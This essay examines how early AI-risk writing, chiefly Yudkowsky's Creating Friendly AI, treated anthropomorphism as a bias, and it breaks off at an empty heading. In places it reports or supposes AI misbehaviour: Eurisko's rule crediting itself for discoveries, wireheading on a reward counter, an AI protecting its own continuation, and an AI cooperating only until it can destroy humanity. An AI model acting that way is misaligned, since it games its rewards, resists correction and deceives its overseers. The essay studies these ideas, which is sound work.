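# Anthropomorphism as a Diagnosed Bias in Early AI Risk Writing

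## What anthropomorphism means and who was writing about AI risk around 2000

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties, such as emotions, motives or limits of attention, to something that is not human. For example, someone might insult an artificial intelligence and expect it to take offence because they and everyone they have met would. Between 2001 and 2008, a small group of writers on the risks of advanced AI argued that this expectation needs substantial justification. In their view, resentment is a mechanism that evolved in certain animals, and an AI will not have it unless a programmer builds it in. They attributed the expectation to a habit of predicting a machine's behaviour from one's own, mostly without noticing, which leads people to expect human motives where none need exist.

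Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, gave the diagnosis its fullest early form. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document of nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and attributed it to human instincts for dealing with other minds. Those instincts evolved when the only other intelligent beings were human, so evolution never favoured an instinct that switches off when it meets a different kind of mind. Conscious beliefs add to the bias. Someone who believes that romantic love is the meaning of life, for example, will quickly think of reasons why every AI must fall in love. Yudkowsky remarked that almost everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien, yet is shocked by each specific way in which they differ from humans.

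### False conclusion, fallacy and bias

Definitions of anthropomorphism differ on whether it has to be a mistake. *On seeing human* (2007), a psychology paper, defines it as a tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motives or emotions to the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents, and leaves open whether the agents have them. Yudkowsky's glossary says that anthropomorphic thinking *mistakenly* credits minds in general with properties specific to human minds, to naturally evolved minds, or to social animals that deceive one another imperfectly. Under this definition, anyone who calls a forecast anthropomorphic is also claiming that it is wrong, which still has to be shown.

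A critic who calls a claim anthropomorphic may be making any of at least three charges. In the example of the insulted AI, the critic may mean that the AI will not in fact resent the insult. This is a charge of *false conclusion*, and only facts about the machine can settle it.

Or the critic may object to the reasoning "I would resent this, therefore it will". This charge of *fallacy* holds even if the AI turns out to be resentful, because someone may have designed it that way and the forecaster was merely lucky. It also allows that people can have good reasons for describing nonhumans in human terms. Karlsson's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes how scholars who study animals have tried to recast anthropomorphism from an absolute fallacy into a habit of language that people may or may not use fallaciously.

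To call anthropomorphism a *bias* is to claim that people systematically tend towards humanlike predictions without realising it, even against their own stated beliefs. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a cognitive bias in this sense and traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who listed among the "Idols of the Tribe" the false belief that human sense is the measure of things. Showing such a bias requires experiments on people. But according to *On seeing human*, the tendency is common but "not invariant". It depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much a person wants to explain the thing's behaviour, and how much that person wants company. A finding about churchgoers or undergraduates may therefore not hold for engineers.

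These three charges should be kept apart because proving one does not prove another. A forecaster can be biased and still be right, or reason badly without being biased. *Creating Friendly AI* makes all three charges. Its glossary concerns false attributions, its chapter on anthropomorphism opens with the bias, and Yudkowsky objects to an inference when he tells readers that they "can't reason from that to AIs". He did not commit himself to the view that AIs must be unlike us. He advised readers who felt sure that the first AIs would be humanlike in some respect to picture the alien version as clearly as they could before comparing the two.

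### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The people who first read this argument were already enthusiasts for thinking machines. In the 1990s the Extropy Institute, an organisation of technological optimists, ran an email list where much of this circle met. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page introducing a browsable archive, names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the list's members. Yudkowsky (1999) described the list's favoured topics as spectacular technology, futuristic psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. He did so in *LIST*, a message announcing a new, more selective forum for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence) as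 fast as possible. The forum's rules excluded debate over whether such a future was desirable, along with nearly all ethics and philosophy. The announcement discusses money, recruits and practical projects, but not danger.

Discussion of the danger followed soon afterwards. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, to 6 February 2000. On 27 July that year, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The writers who warned about AI therefore also meant to build one, and this influenced how they used the diagnosis of anthropomorphism.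 In 2001 they used it at least as much to dispel fear as to spread it. Yudkowsky complained that people who expect an AI to rebel will try to cripple or enslave it, when they ought to be designing one that has no wish to rebel.

Yudkowsky (2001) sent the first full draft to the Extropians in April 2001 in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* He offered the draft to "the academic and futurist communities" and asked readers to check the list of frequent questions before sending comments, because he kept receiving the same ones. Seven headings in its table of contents contain the word "anthropomorphism" or "anthropomorphic", on topics as different as capitalism, political rebellion and evolution.

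Yudkowsky thought these readers got their picture of AI largely from fiction. He blamed films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*, though he liked both, for spreading the expectation that AIs will be hostile in a human way. He also dismissed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the commandments built into Asimov's fictional robots, as an anthropomorphic literary device. Stories need conflict, and the most visible conflict is between two human wills. Some futurists therefore thought of relations with AIs as relations between people, seeing AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray us, or comrades whose affection might not last.

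This claim rests on Yudkowsky's impression of his correspondents, not on a survey. He also drew on fiction himself. He referred readers to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* for a concrete picture of life after the Singularity, though he thought most of it was wrong. He borrowed the pronouns "ve" and "ver" for AIs from another Egan novel, because he thought "he" or "she" would imply mental features an AI would not have.

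### Seed AI, Friendly AI and two kinds of goal

A *seed AI* is an AI designed to understand and improve its own workings, with each improved version making further improvements. Yudkowsky's default case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He thought this was the most likely outcome and also the right one to plan for, much as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects. If the AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, people cannot later correct a wrong guess about its motives.

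*Friendly AI* is AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make real plans in pursuit of goals. The capital F marks a technical term for outward behaviour. The term does not imply that the machine feels friendly or that its designers have copied the human instinct for friendship.

The remaining terms concern goals. An agent wants a *supergoal* for its own sake and a *subgoal* only because it expects the subgoal to lead to something else. For example, a person gets into the car to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to earn money. In the design that Yudkowsky proposed, a subgoal's desirability comes from the desirability of the outcome it is predicted to lead to. If outcome A has a desirability of 14.81 and event E has an 83 per cent chance of bringing A about, then, other things being equal, E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81,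 or 12.29. E keeps that value only as long as A's desirability and the prediction stay the same. Such a mind's actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its wants, so if it wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire.

An insulted AI may work out that a sharp reply discourages further interruptions, and so give one. But the reply is only a subgoal, so the AI has no reason to repeat it once it learns that sharp replies only provoke people. Humans, by contrast, hold grudges against people they will never meet again, even when doing so harms them badly. An onlooker can't tell from the reply alone whether it was calculated or resentful, and Yudkowsky suspected that many mistaken speculations about Friendly AI came from confusing supergoals with subgoals.

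The scheme is much tidier than any human mind. Yudkowsky could not find a single level at which human supergoals sit (it could be a person's philosophy, the emotions, or pleasure and pain) and called the whole arrangement a "godawful mess". The scheme also describes a mind that somebody designs. He accepted that a box labelled "Goal B" on a diagram might correspond to a tangle of memories in the real system, but he assumed that any AI operating in the real world would pursue goals.

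### What evolutionary psychology supplied

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting no resentment came from evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind, including its emotions, as a collection of adaptations. His main source was a 1992 essay by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. He wrote that he had not understood evolution until he read it.

Yudkowsky took from it the concept of a *complex functional adaptation*, an evolved trait with many interdependent parts, such as an eye or the instinct to retaliate. In his account, such a trait cannot arise in one mutation. If part B helps an animal only when part A is already there, natural selection cannot reliably favour B until A is common in the population. The same applies to a part C that depends on both. Because each part must be nearly universal before the next can spread, the basic design of the human mind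 must be the same in everyone, despite surface differences.

The capacity to resent is the product of a long and particular history, so it will not appear by accident in a program without that history. The same theory helps explain why people expect it to. People notice how they differ from one another but overlook the mental machinery they all share, so when they imagine a new mind, they assume it has that machinery too.

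Tooby and Cosmides also supplied the idea that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". People get angry when insulted because anger helped their ancestors reproduce. They do not calculate whether it will help them do the same, and they get angry whether or not it does.

Readers were not easily persuaded, and Yudkowsky had one conversation so often that he called it the "Standard" discussion. Someone asks what will happen if the AI decides to do something only a human would want. Yudkowsky answers that such a desire is a complex functional adaptation, and these do not materialise in source code. The questioner objects that the AI will adopt the behaviour anyway because it is useful. Yudkowsky agrees, but only as a subgoal and only where it serves the supergoals. The questioner then says the AI will turn the behaviour into an instinct, because instincts are more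 efficient. Yudkowsky replies that the gain in speed would be tiny for a fast serial computer, and that a Friendly AI would not accept a catastrophe in exchange for it.

I find this a good answer to people who think that human drives come free with intelligence.

This argument is weaker against someone who expects an AI to acquire the drives another way, since a builder might add them on purpose or copy them from people.

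### Theories of anthropomorphism itself

Other scholars had been asking why people see humanity where there is none. In *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Guthrie (1993) based a theory of religion on anthropomorphism, which he explained as a bet. Because the world is ambiguous, people have to guess at what they perceive, and they do best to start with the possibility that would matter most if it were true, which is usually the presence of another human. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, but the opposite mistake could be fatal. The strategy produces many small mistakes, but its few successes are important enough to justify them.

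The betting is involuntary, so understanding it does not stop it. On the evening his publisher accepted the book, Guthrie was walking under an umbrella in a downpour when water hit his legs from the side. He felt indignant at the unfairness until he saw that it came from a lawn sprinkler. Hawley, a physicist, reports cheering on a small neural network as it learned to add binary numbers, and still feeling some of the excitement after rebuilding its arithmetic by hand in a spreadsheet. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate how a bias could persist in someone who knows better.

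Guthrie's theory fits the AI case only in part. It explains why people detect a mind where there is none, whereas the futurists were arguing about what kind of mind a real AI would have. Guthrie also calls anthropomorphism a good bet because its errors have minor consequences, but an error about a superintelligence might have serious ones. And he rejected as insufficient the idea that people use their good knowledge of themselves to explain what they know less well, since self-knowledge is no more reliable than other knowledge. That idea is close to the futurists' account, in which people predict an AI's behavior by consulting themselves. Guthrie's later restatement, *Religion as Anthropomorphism* (2016), is closer to their account, because it holds that our model for any agent with intentions is our concept of the human mind.

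The psychologist Linnda Caporael had brought computers into the discussion in 1986. She treated anthropomorphism as people's default way of seeing things until something contradicts it, and paired it with *mechanomorphism*, the habit of thinking in terms of machines. Neither Guthrie nor Caporael appears in the bibliography of *Creating Friendly AI*. Research on anthropomorphism entered the AI risk literature later, when Yudkowsky cited experiments on people's ideas of God in his 2008 chapter.

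Mechanomorphism has several senses. Karlsson uses it for attributing mechanical properties to things that are not mechanical, such as animals. Applied to AI, it means expecting an AI to behave like a simple, literal machine, which is the opposite error to anthropomorphism. The model for such a machine is the golem of folklore, a made creature that follows the words of an order without understanding its purpose. In one version that Yudkowsky quotes, the golem polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper.

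## Human motives wrongly expected of machines in Creating Friendly AI (2001)

Yudkowsky thought that most stories about dangerous machines drew less on the golem than on the djinn, who twists a wish because he resents taking orders. In chapter 4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", he tried to identify the features of thought that belong to humans and not to minds in general. If our instincts for reading minds have no built-in limit, a motive that feels inevitable to us may still be peculiar to humans, so he examined the candidates one at a time: retaliation, selfishness, pain and pleasure, self-serving belief and rebellion. Although he hoped no Friendly AI would ever hit anybody, he gave retaliation the fullest treatment because it is easy to explain and represents the others well.

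### A punch in the nose

If someone punches a human in the nose, the victim's blood races, adrenaline surges and hands form fists before any thought occurs. Not hitting back takes admirable restraint. If someone punches a young AI, its attention shifts to an unexpected, unwelcome event, but nothing else happens automatically, so the AI has to work out any further response.

An AI with no social concepts that is punched in the nose might resolve not to stand in that spot again. A slightly older AI, which already explains human actions by human thoughts, will suspect that the punch was deliberate. It may infer that the human intended the punch, foresaw the damage and wanted it. Moving to another spot then looks useless, because the human can aim at the nose wherever it is. Yudkowsky laid out the chain of causes in a footnote. An unknown motive gives the human the goal of damaging the AI, which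 leads to the goal of punching it, and then to the goal of putting a fist in a certain place at a certain speed. Because the nose is still there, the fist hits it and causes damage. To prevent another punch, the AI could block the collision, change the human's decision or remove the original motive.

Hitting the human back is not an obvious way to do any of these. A counterpunch by itself only harms a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compared it to changing your shirt because the fire alarm has gone off. His young AI instead asks whether the punch it received was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose now and then. Once a programmer has explained that being punched does no good, the AI asks the attacker to change his goals so that he no longer values this outcome.

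To get from there to a counterpunch, the AI needs several ideas that humans have from the start. It needs the idea of "me" as a target. An AI will probably learn to separate what is inside it from what is outside, but this line need not matter more to it than the line between its memory and its disk space. It therefore has no special reason to guess that the attacker wants to hurt *it*, as opposed to its memory chips or the work they do. (If a technophobe pulled memory out of a traffic-control AI, it might suppose that he wanted a traffic jam.)

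The AI also needs the idea of an opponent. Someone who really hates you will obstruct all your goals just to frustrate you. The AI might learn about this from chess or noughts and crosses, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Human enmities are not quite zero-sum, since even bitter enemies would both rather avoid a nuclear war, but the model works well enough locally. The difficult step is to see that the attacker and the AI might be related as two chess players are. Humans never have to take this step because they are born seeing themselves as players among other players, which is part of what they mean by "I".

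Even then, the AI has no reason to hit back. Humans evolved that reflex because people are less likely to hit someone they expect to retaliate. Yudkowsky mentioned Tit for Tat, the game-theory strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. An AI that knew about it might consider returning the punch, but it would still have to check whether the strategy applies, since Tit for Tat succeeds only if some of the other players respond to how they are treated. Returning the punch would probably do the AI more harm than good, because onlookers who tolerate a brawl between humans would want to kill a machine that joined in. Yudkowsky preferred that the AI dodge or call the programmers, one of whom could punch the attacker without provoking the same reaction.

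Yudkowsky did not expect real AIs to be this innocent. A seed AI would have read widely on the internet and met thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans retaliate. An unintelligent one might even copy the response from fiction, and an AI beyond human intelligence would know all about social life. The story is a thought experiment about an imaginary design, so it isn't evidence of how a real machine would react, but it shows how many assumptions are built into a human reflex. It also separates two easily confused predictions: that an AI might *choose* to retaliate, which Yudkowsky accepted, and that it would *need* to, which he denied.

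### Why the AI would not make it an instinct

A seed AI that found retaliation useful could rewrite itself to retaliate automatically. Humans retaliate by instinct, and Yudkowsky's correspondents kept telling him that an instinct is more efficient than a calculation. He replied that instincts are more efficient for humans because of how humans came about and what their brains are made of.

Evolution could not have produced the calculation first, because the reflex to punch back is much older than the general intelligence needed to do the calculating. Natural selection also builds in small steps, each immediately useful, and abstract knowledge doesn't come in such steps. If genes could store beliefs, the first one stored would be "Punching back is good", because the reasons it is good take much longer to state. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had found a gene that stored any belief.

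The brain's hardware also favours reflexes. Creating Friendly AI describes it as a hundred trillion synapses running at about 200 ticks a second, so it can do a vast number of things at once but very few in quick succession. A human who had to reason his way to a counterpunch would be far too slow, so the brain has to prepare its responses in advance. The paper's hypothetical AI has the opposite strengths, with 32 processors running at two billion ticks a second. The first time someone punched it, it might need long conversations with the programmers about evolutionary psychology to understand what had happened. The second time, it could retrace the reasoning in a tenth or a hundredth of a second.

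An instinct would therefore save the AI about a millisecond. Yudkowsky guessed that this would make the whole response 0.01 per cent faster, or perhaps 1 per cent, because most of the computing goes into moving the arm or composing a rebuke. But the AI would sometimes hit people when it would have decided against it after calculating the consequences. It has to decide whether to adopt the instinct using its current goals, and every such blow is a mistake by those goals. So the worse the consequences of an instinct would be, the more reason the AI has to refuse it.

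This depends on the calculation taking little computing time. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that an extra step can become very noticeable when a program has to repeat it inside a loop, so even his AI would have grounds for some shortcuts. He also accepted that shortcuts can misfire, and invented an example of an error no human would make. For eight weeks a programmer asks the AI the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has got into the habit of starting with "six", answers "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky used this example because he had noticed that when people worried about an AI's habits getting out of hand, they usually chose a habit like self-preservation, which humans already have other reasons to care about.

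### Selfishness as something added

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean any *observer-centred goal system*, one in which an agent's goals revolve around the agent itself. Even a devoted parent has such a system, because natural selection favoured kindness to one's own children, relatives and partners in exchange. Human goals have much the same structure in everyone, but they contain the word "I", which refers to a different person in each case.

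*Creating Friendly AI* traces human self-concern to natural selection, which has acted mainly on individuals ever since living things were blobs competing in a sea. That pressure has not shaped an AI that people design. The paper suggests that if you pointed straight at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn around to see what was behind it. If you asked about its own welfare, it would say "The welfare of what?" It may care a great deal about the humans nearby without counting itself as another person to care about. An older AI would understand the question but still not find it persuasive.

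Yudkowsky found that people had particular trouble accepting that an AI need not be selfish. They tended to imagine either a saint who had renounced his own interests or a slave whose masters had suppressed them. Both pictures start with a selfish mind and remove the selfishness, so it is natural to fear that it will return. Yudkowsky's AI never had it, because selfishness is "something that's added, not something that's taken away". He thought that nobody could keep a selfish mind enslaved once it could rewrite itself, so Friendly AI would be hopeless if selfishness came automatically with intelligence. He called the absence of a selfish goal system the foundation stone of Friendly AI, and said that what he had shown about retaliation, taken as a general truth, was one of the only reasons Friendliness is possible at all.

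Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some idea of itself and would have to look after itself to get anything done. It would probably form its self-concept from the bottom up, noticing particular subsystems before the mind they make up. Many of its plans would involve improving its own parts, but it would not therefore have to value itself for its own sake. Yudkowsky compared this to his computer, which figured in many of his plans although he did not value it for its own sake.

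The claim that a goal system will come to value itself simply because it does the valuing is harder to answer. Yudkowsky replied that it should then value the *goal system*, which is only one component of the AI. Humans value the whole human being, which makes sense if selfishness comes from evolution, because the whole human being is what reproduces. The reply is ingenious and gives a good reason to think that human selfishness did not come from self-reference, but it doesn't rule out a machine forming some odd attachment to one of its own components.

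Some people wanted to make AIs selfish on purpose because they expected competing AIs to be more efficient. Yudkowsky doubted the economics and warned that these AIs would not have human selfishness, which other instincts hold in check. The proposals he had heard made self-valuation the AI's only supergoal, which he thought would make it selfish in the way a bacterium is. He also argued that mistakenly building selfish AIs would be worse than mistakenly building selfless ones. A Friendly AI could correct the error, but a selfish one would be much harder to change back.

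### Pain and pleasure

Yudkowsky often heard that any superintelligence must maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, since nothing else would be rational. He replied that pain makes whatever caused the trouble less likely to happen again, signals damage, and draws attention away from everything else. It also continues when nothing can be done, and can drive a person insane. Evolution produced this system before general intelligence existed to do the same jobs deliberately.

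An AI could deliberately learn from its mistakes and protect itself from further injury. Suppose it is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction delayed it, give more weight to the routines that had been prompting it to look at the floor, and give less to the ones that drew its attention away. If it has broken a toe, it can reason that putting weight on the fracture will make it worse at crossing rooms in future, and walk carefully until someone repairs it. Some of the learning needs no extra step, because every plan includes a prediction that the action will lead to the goal. A failed plan is evidence against that prediction, so an AI that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will then rate the action lower.

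A stronger version of the objection is that whatever signal tells an AI it has succeeded will become what it really wants, a failure researchers call *wireheading*. If the AI has a counter of goals achieved, for example, it might consume whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers in the counter. Yudkowsky argued that, by the same logic, the AI should come to prefer merely *believing* that the counter is high. His main answer, though, was that an AI choosing between futures judges each one by the goals it has now. It would therefore think "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!" when it imagined a future in which its goal system had broken down and reported enormous pleasure.

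In Yudkowsky's design, the AI judges every change to itself by its present goals, the same principle that kept it from adopting a retaliation instinct. In the document's list of frequent questions, he answered the one about pain and pleasure by saying that his design uses neither. His examples show that a mind could learn from its mistakes without suffering, so pleasure and pain are not logically necessary. The examples are much less reassuring about an AI whose builders decide to steer it with a reward signal.

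### The candidate who believes his own promises

Humans also hold flattering beliefs about themselves, which Yudkowsky explained with a story set twenty thousand years ago. Four equally competent people want to be chief. The first admits he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else would. The third also wants to serve the tribe but believes, honestly but wrongly, that he will do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies, promising to do better than everyone.

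A candidate who openly wants the perks gives nobody a reason to support him. A modest candidate has no campaign promise to make, and a liar has to get past people who have evolved to detect lies. A self-deceived candidate can sincerely make wonderful promises, so he gathers the most supporters. Over many generations, selection will favour people who overrate themselves and sincerely believe they seek power for the good of others.

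An AI has no such history. Yudkowsky wrote that it was as likely to start slanting its beliefs in favour of a randomly chosen tadpole as in its own favour. To reproduce the human bias, someone would have to create a society of AIs that could compete and cooperate, and that could lie or tell the truth in their politics. The AIs would also need something like a face, which reveals what a speaker believes and is hard to fake. He thought this could not happen by accident, and that doing it on purpose would take recklessness "far above and beyond the call of mad science".

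He cited no anthropology for the story about the chief, so it is only an illustration. Still, this is the chapter's most useful argument about a single trait, because he identifies the conditions that would produce the bias. Anyone who expects an AI to flatter itself can check whether those conditions, or others with the same effect, apply to that AI.

### Rebellion, and the AIs in films

Yudkowsky dealt with AI rebellion in only two paragraphs because he thought the earlier arguments had settled it. He argued that humans evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status, and overthrow and replace the chief because, for millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and the best mates. An AI whose Friendliness had failed might well do things that people would call hostile, but not out of resentment. To readers who asked whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead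 of humanity's, he replied: "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

Creating Friendly AI goes further and guarantees that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about humans having become obsolete, like the dinosaurs. This guarantee is stronger than the paper's own reasoning supports, because an AI might make such a speech as a subgoal, for instance to demoralise people, just as it might return a punch.

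The speech comes from *The Matrix*, and Yudkowsky followed his remarks on rebellion with a list of film clichés. In these, all AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans. A good AI that turns evil instantly acquires all the negative human emotions, and an AI unmoved by thousands of deaths feels remorse at killing its creator. A few of the clichés are closer to mechanomorphism, such as the AI that recites every figure to more decimal places than anyone needs. Yudkowsky thought films were wrong about an AI's motives, but he did not think they exaggerated its abilities. He marked as fairly realistic the clichés that an AI on board a spaceship can beat any of the crew at chess and that a newborn AI can take over the world's computer networks in five minutes.

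In his notes on *Terminator 2*, Yudkowsky distinguished between giving a machine human traits and explaining how it got them. In the version shown in cinemas, the friendly machine picks up human behaviour just by being around humans. About twenty minutes of cut footage include a scene in which the boy John Connor flips a switch that lets the machine's neural-network chip learn, and another in which he tells it to acquire human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the shorter version was the better film, but that the longer one gave the better explanation because it showed what caused the human traits.

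### Where else a human motive could come from

Throughout *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that complex functional adaptations do not appear spontaneously in source code, and he called this assumption fundamental. On this assumption, an AI will not have the urge to retaliate, because nobody has written that urge into its code or put the AI under the pressures that produced it in our ancestors.

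This argument is convincing for a motive as intricate as human retaliation, which even includes a sense of proportion, so that a punch usually provokes a punch and not a bullet. Those who predict a resentful AI therefore have to explain what would make it resentful. But there may be more possible causes than Yudkowsky allowed for.

Some human motives have simple versions, which the rule about pizzas does not exclude. Yudkowsky described a focus on the observer as the simplest mechanism available to evolution, and the bacterial selfishness he warned against would need only one badly chosen supergoal. To exclude such simple motives, he needed his separate claim that nothing would push an AI towards valuing itself more than a tadpole in a puddle. He conceded that self-valuing malfunctions may be more frequent than others, because a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the AI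 than the tadpole, but he maintained that they would be no more likely to "carry through".

Later in the document, he quoted a real example from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who in 1983 described Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule quickly rose almost to the maximum rating of 999, and at first Lenat's team could not see why. They discovered that whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's scoring system rewarded whatever got the credit, and this was enough to favour a rule that took credit it had not earned, even though the program had no tribal past and nothing like a human ego. Another faulty rule had the opposite tendency and was among the first that Eurisko eliminated. It stated that all rules invented by the machine were terrible and should be eliminated.

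Lenat's team stopped the credit-taking by putting a small part of the code where the program could not modify it. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not for a mature one, which would have to recognise harmful changes to itself and reject them. So his claim that self-valuing malfunctions would not take hold applies to an AI that can foresee the results of changing itself. Eurisko could not foresee them, and an AI might do a lot of damage before it learned how.

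Emotions might also arise without any dedicated mechanism. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) traced emotions to interactions between a mind's motives, beliefs and perceptions. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Sloman made the same argument on Usenet, replying to a January 1990 message which suggested that emotions might emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world. If this is right, a robot with several motives and limited attention may have emotions that did not evolve and that nobody programmed.

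Yudkowsky was impatient with talk of emergence, which he thought people used to justify any prediction they liked. He asked anyone who predicted an emergent failure to describe a specific way it could happen, though he granted that a poorly supported prediction could still be right. Sloman and Croucher did propose a mechanism, but it explains alarm or frustration better than it explains a grudge. Yudkowsky's punched AI already has a little of this mechanism, since an unwelcome event seizes its attention. Sloman and Croucher's theory therefore makes it more likely that an AI would have something like emotions, but does not show that it would have the particular ones people fear.

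Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries wanted to evolve AIs instead of designing them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he later recalled persuading one would-be builder, who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, that finding the right measure of fitness would not be enough. In 2001 he argued that even an evolved AI would not end up like us, because the selection pressures would be different. If AIs competed at chess and only the winners were copied, they would evolve an instinct to protect pawns, but none to protect their own memory, which nothing in the game threatens. Even a desire to reproduce would be reduced to a desire to win at chess, because winning would be the only way to reproduce. This is a good reason not to expect *human* motives from evolution in a computer, but it doesn't make the results safe. Yudkowsky said he did not know what blind evolution on a huge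 scale would produce, except that it would probably not be Friendly.

The argument depends most of all on Yudkowsky's picture of how people would build AI. Programmers would design the goal system, and the AI would be able to read its own source code and would want nothing except its supergoals and whatever serves them. He stated that his theory of intelligence was not based on neural networks. Readers often asked whether a subgoal such as curiosity might grow stronger until it overthrew Friendliness. He answered that the "strength" of a thought was a human concept that might make no sense outside neural networks. If a subgoal did behave independently, he said, there must be a bug in the code, and the AI would see it as a bug. These answers are reasonable for the machine he had in mind, but they do not automatically apply to one whose motives come from a training process that nobody fully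 understands.

Finally, an AI may behave in a human way without having the human motive. Yudkowsky called a subgoal *convergent* if it helps with so many different supergoals that it will turn up without anyone designing it. The clearest example is becoming more effective, and another is often staying in existence. He distinguished the latter from human self-preservation, because an ordinary goal system needs the future to contain some capable agent with the same goals, but it doesn't matter which one. An AI that could finish its task would have no reason to survive afterwards. But in the usual case, where the AI is the only agent with its goals and its work is never done, it will protect itself much as a selfish one would. Someone who predicts this by asking what he would do in the AI's place will reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yudkowsky even counted converting human bodies into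 computing hardware as a convergent subgoal, although he insisted that no such subgoal could override a supergoal of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky was reassuring about malice but much less so about mistakes. Near the end of the chapter, he wrote that he was not trying to show that there was nothing to worry about, only that Hollywood had trained people to worry about the wrong things. If complex motives do not appear by chance, neither do the good ones. An AI of roughly human ability would find it useful to cooperate with people, but friendship that outlasts its usefulness is not a convergent subgoal, so the programmers would have to build it in.

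## Disputes over proposals to make AI kind, 2001 to 2006

Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents hoped programmers would not have to build lasting friendship into AIs. They wanted to treat AIs well and rely on their gratitude, let selfish AIs compete, or keep a dangerous mind under guard. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that each plan depended on something humans happen to have and an AI might lack.

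### Kindness in return for kindness

Treating AIs well is an attractive idea because good treatment works on people. Yudkowsky agreed that human friendliness is stronger when it is returned, but asked whether this is true of minds in general.

An agent living among rough equals has a reason, whatever its goals, not to annoy those who can hurt it or who have something it wants. Yudkowsky expected that a Friendly AI, a selfish AI, an AI that only wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake and an AI bent on exterminating humanity would all discover the advantages of alliance if they were intelligent enough. An AI's cooperation while it lives among rough equals is therefore poor evidence of what it wants.

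Human friends also stay loyal when loyalty no longer benefits them. Yudkowsky suspected that evolution favoured this stubbornness because fortunes change unexpectedly, and a friend who is no use now may be useful later. People also prefer allies who will not desert them, and are fairly good at spotting those who would. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without this instinct would keep up the alliance only for as long as it needed to, until it was physically able to try to wipe out humanity. He quoted Michael M. Butler's remark that even Robert Axelrod's early book on game theory, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, makes stable cooperation depend on rough parity between the players.

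The plan therefore depends on the AI staying loyal after it becomes more powerful than people. Programmers would have to make it friendly to humanity forever if, and only if, people had been kind to it while it was weak. Yudkowsky could not see why this would be easier than making it friendly unconditionally. The result might also be worse, because a merely grateful AI could "pension us off" with one per cent of the galaxy, as a reward for being its parents, and keep the rest. He admitted that this would be a decent outcome, though not the best available.

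This is a strong argument against relying on reciprocity instead of design. It is weaker against someone who thinks that how people treat an AI might shape what it comes to want, as upbringing shapes a child, because that person sees kindness as part of building the AI. It also doesn't address a separate reason for treating AIs well, which is that they might deserve it.

### Competition among selfish AIs

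Capitalist societies had been far more effective than communist ones, so some thinkers supposed that a community of AIs with separate, selfish goals would outcompete a community of Friendly AIs with shared goals. They reasoned that competition would send resources to whichever AIs used them best, while Friendly AIs would presumably divide everything equally for the common good.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because both kinds of society consist of humans, who have their own goals under either system. An authoritarian society that pretends otherwise suffers because the values people are supposed to have conflict with the ones they do have. AIs that really shared a goal would avoid this conflict, and they would not have to divide resources equally. They would give more to the most effective thinkers if that served the goal. They could also trade with one another or imitate selfishness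 wherever it gave better results, and they could organise themselves in ways that no selfish group could sustain. He thought evolution could produce cooperation among humans only through their self-interest. He therefore saw selfishness as a constraint that capitalism works within rather than the reason for its success.

This is a good reply to the claim about efficiency, but it assumes the AIs would know which of them deserved the resources. Real buyers and sellers reveal a lot of information by competing, and Friendly AIs would have to get it some other way, perhaps by running a simulated market. The reply also does not address the hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do.

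Yudkowsky argued that, for safety, a responsible builder should "take the performance hit" even if Friendly AIs were certain to be less efficient. He thought people could build other sorts of AI, such as ones that were friendly only to those who were friendly in turn, but only later. Friendly AIs had to come first, either to make sure that self-improving minds did not have "superpowers" or to be there to help if something went wrong.

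### The AI as a resentful prisoner

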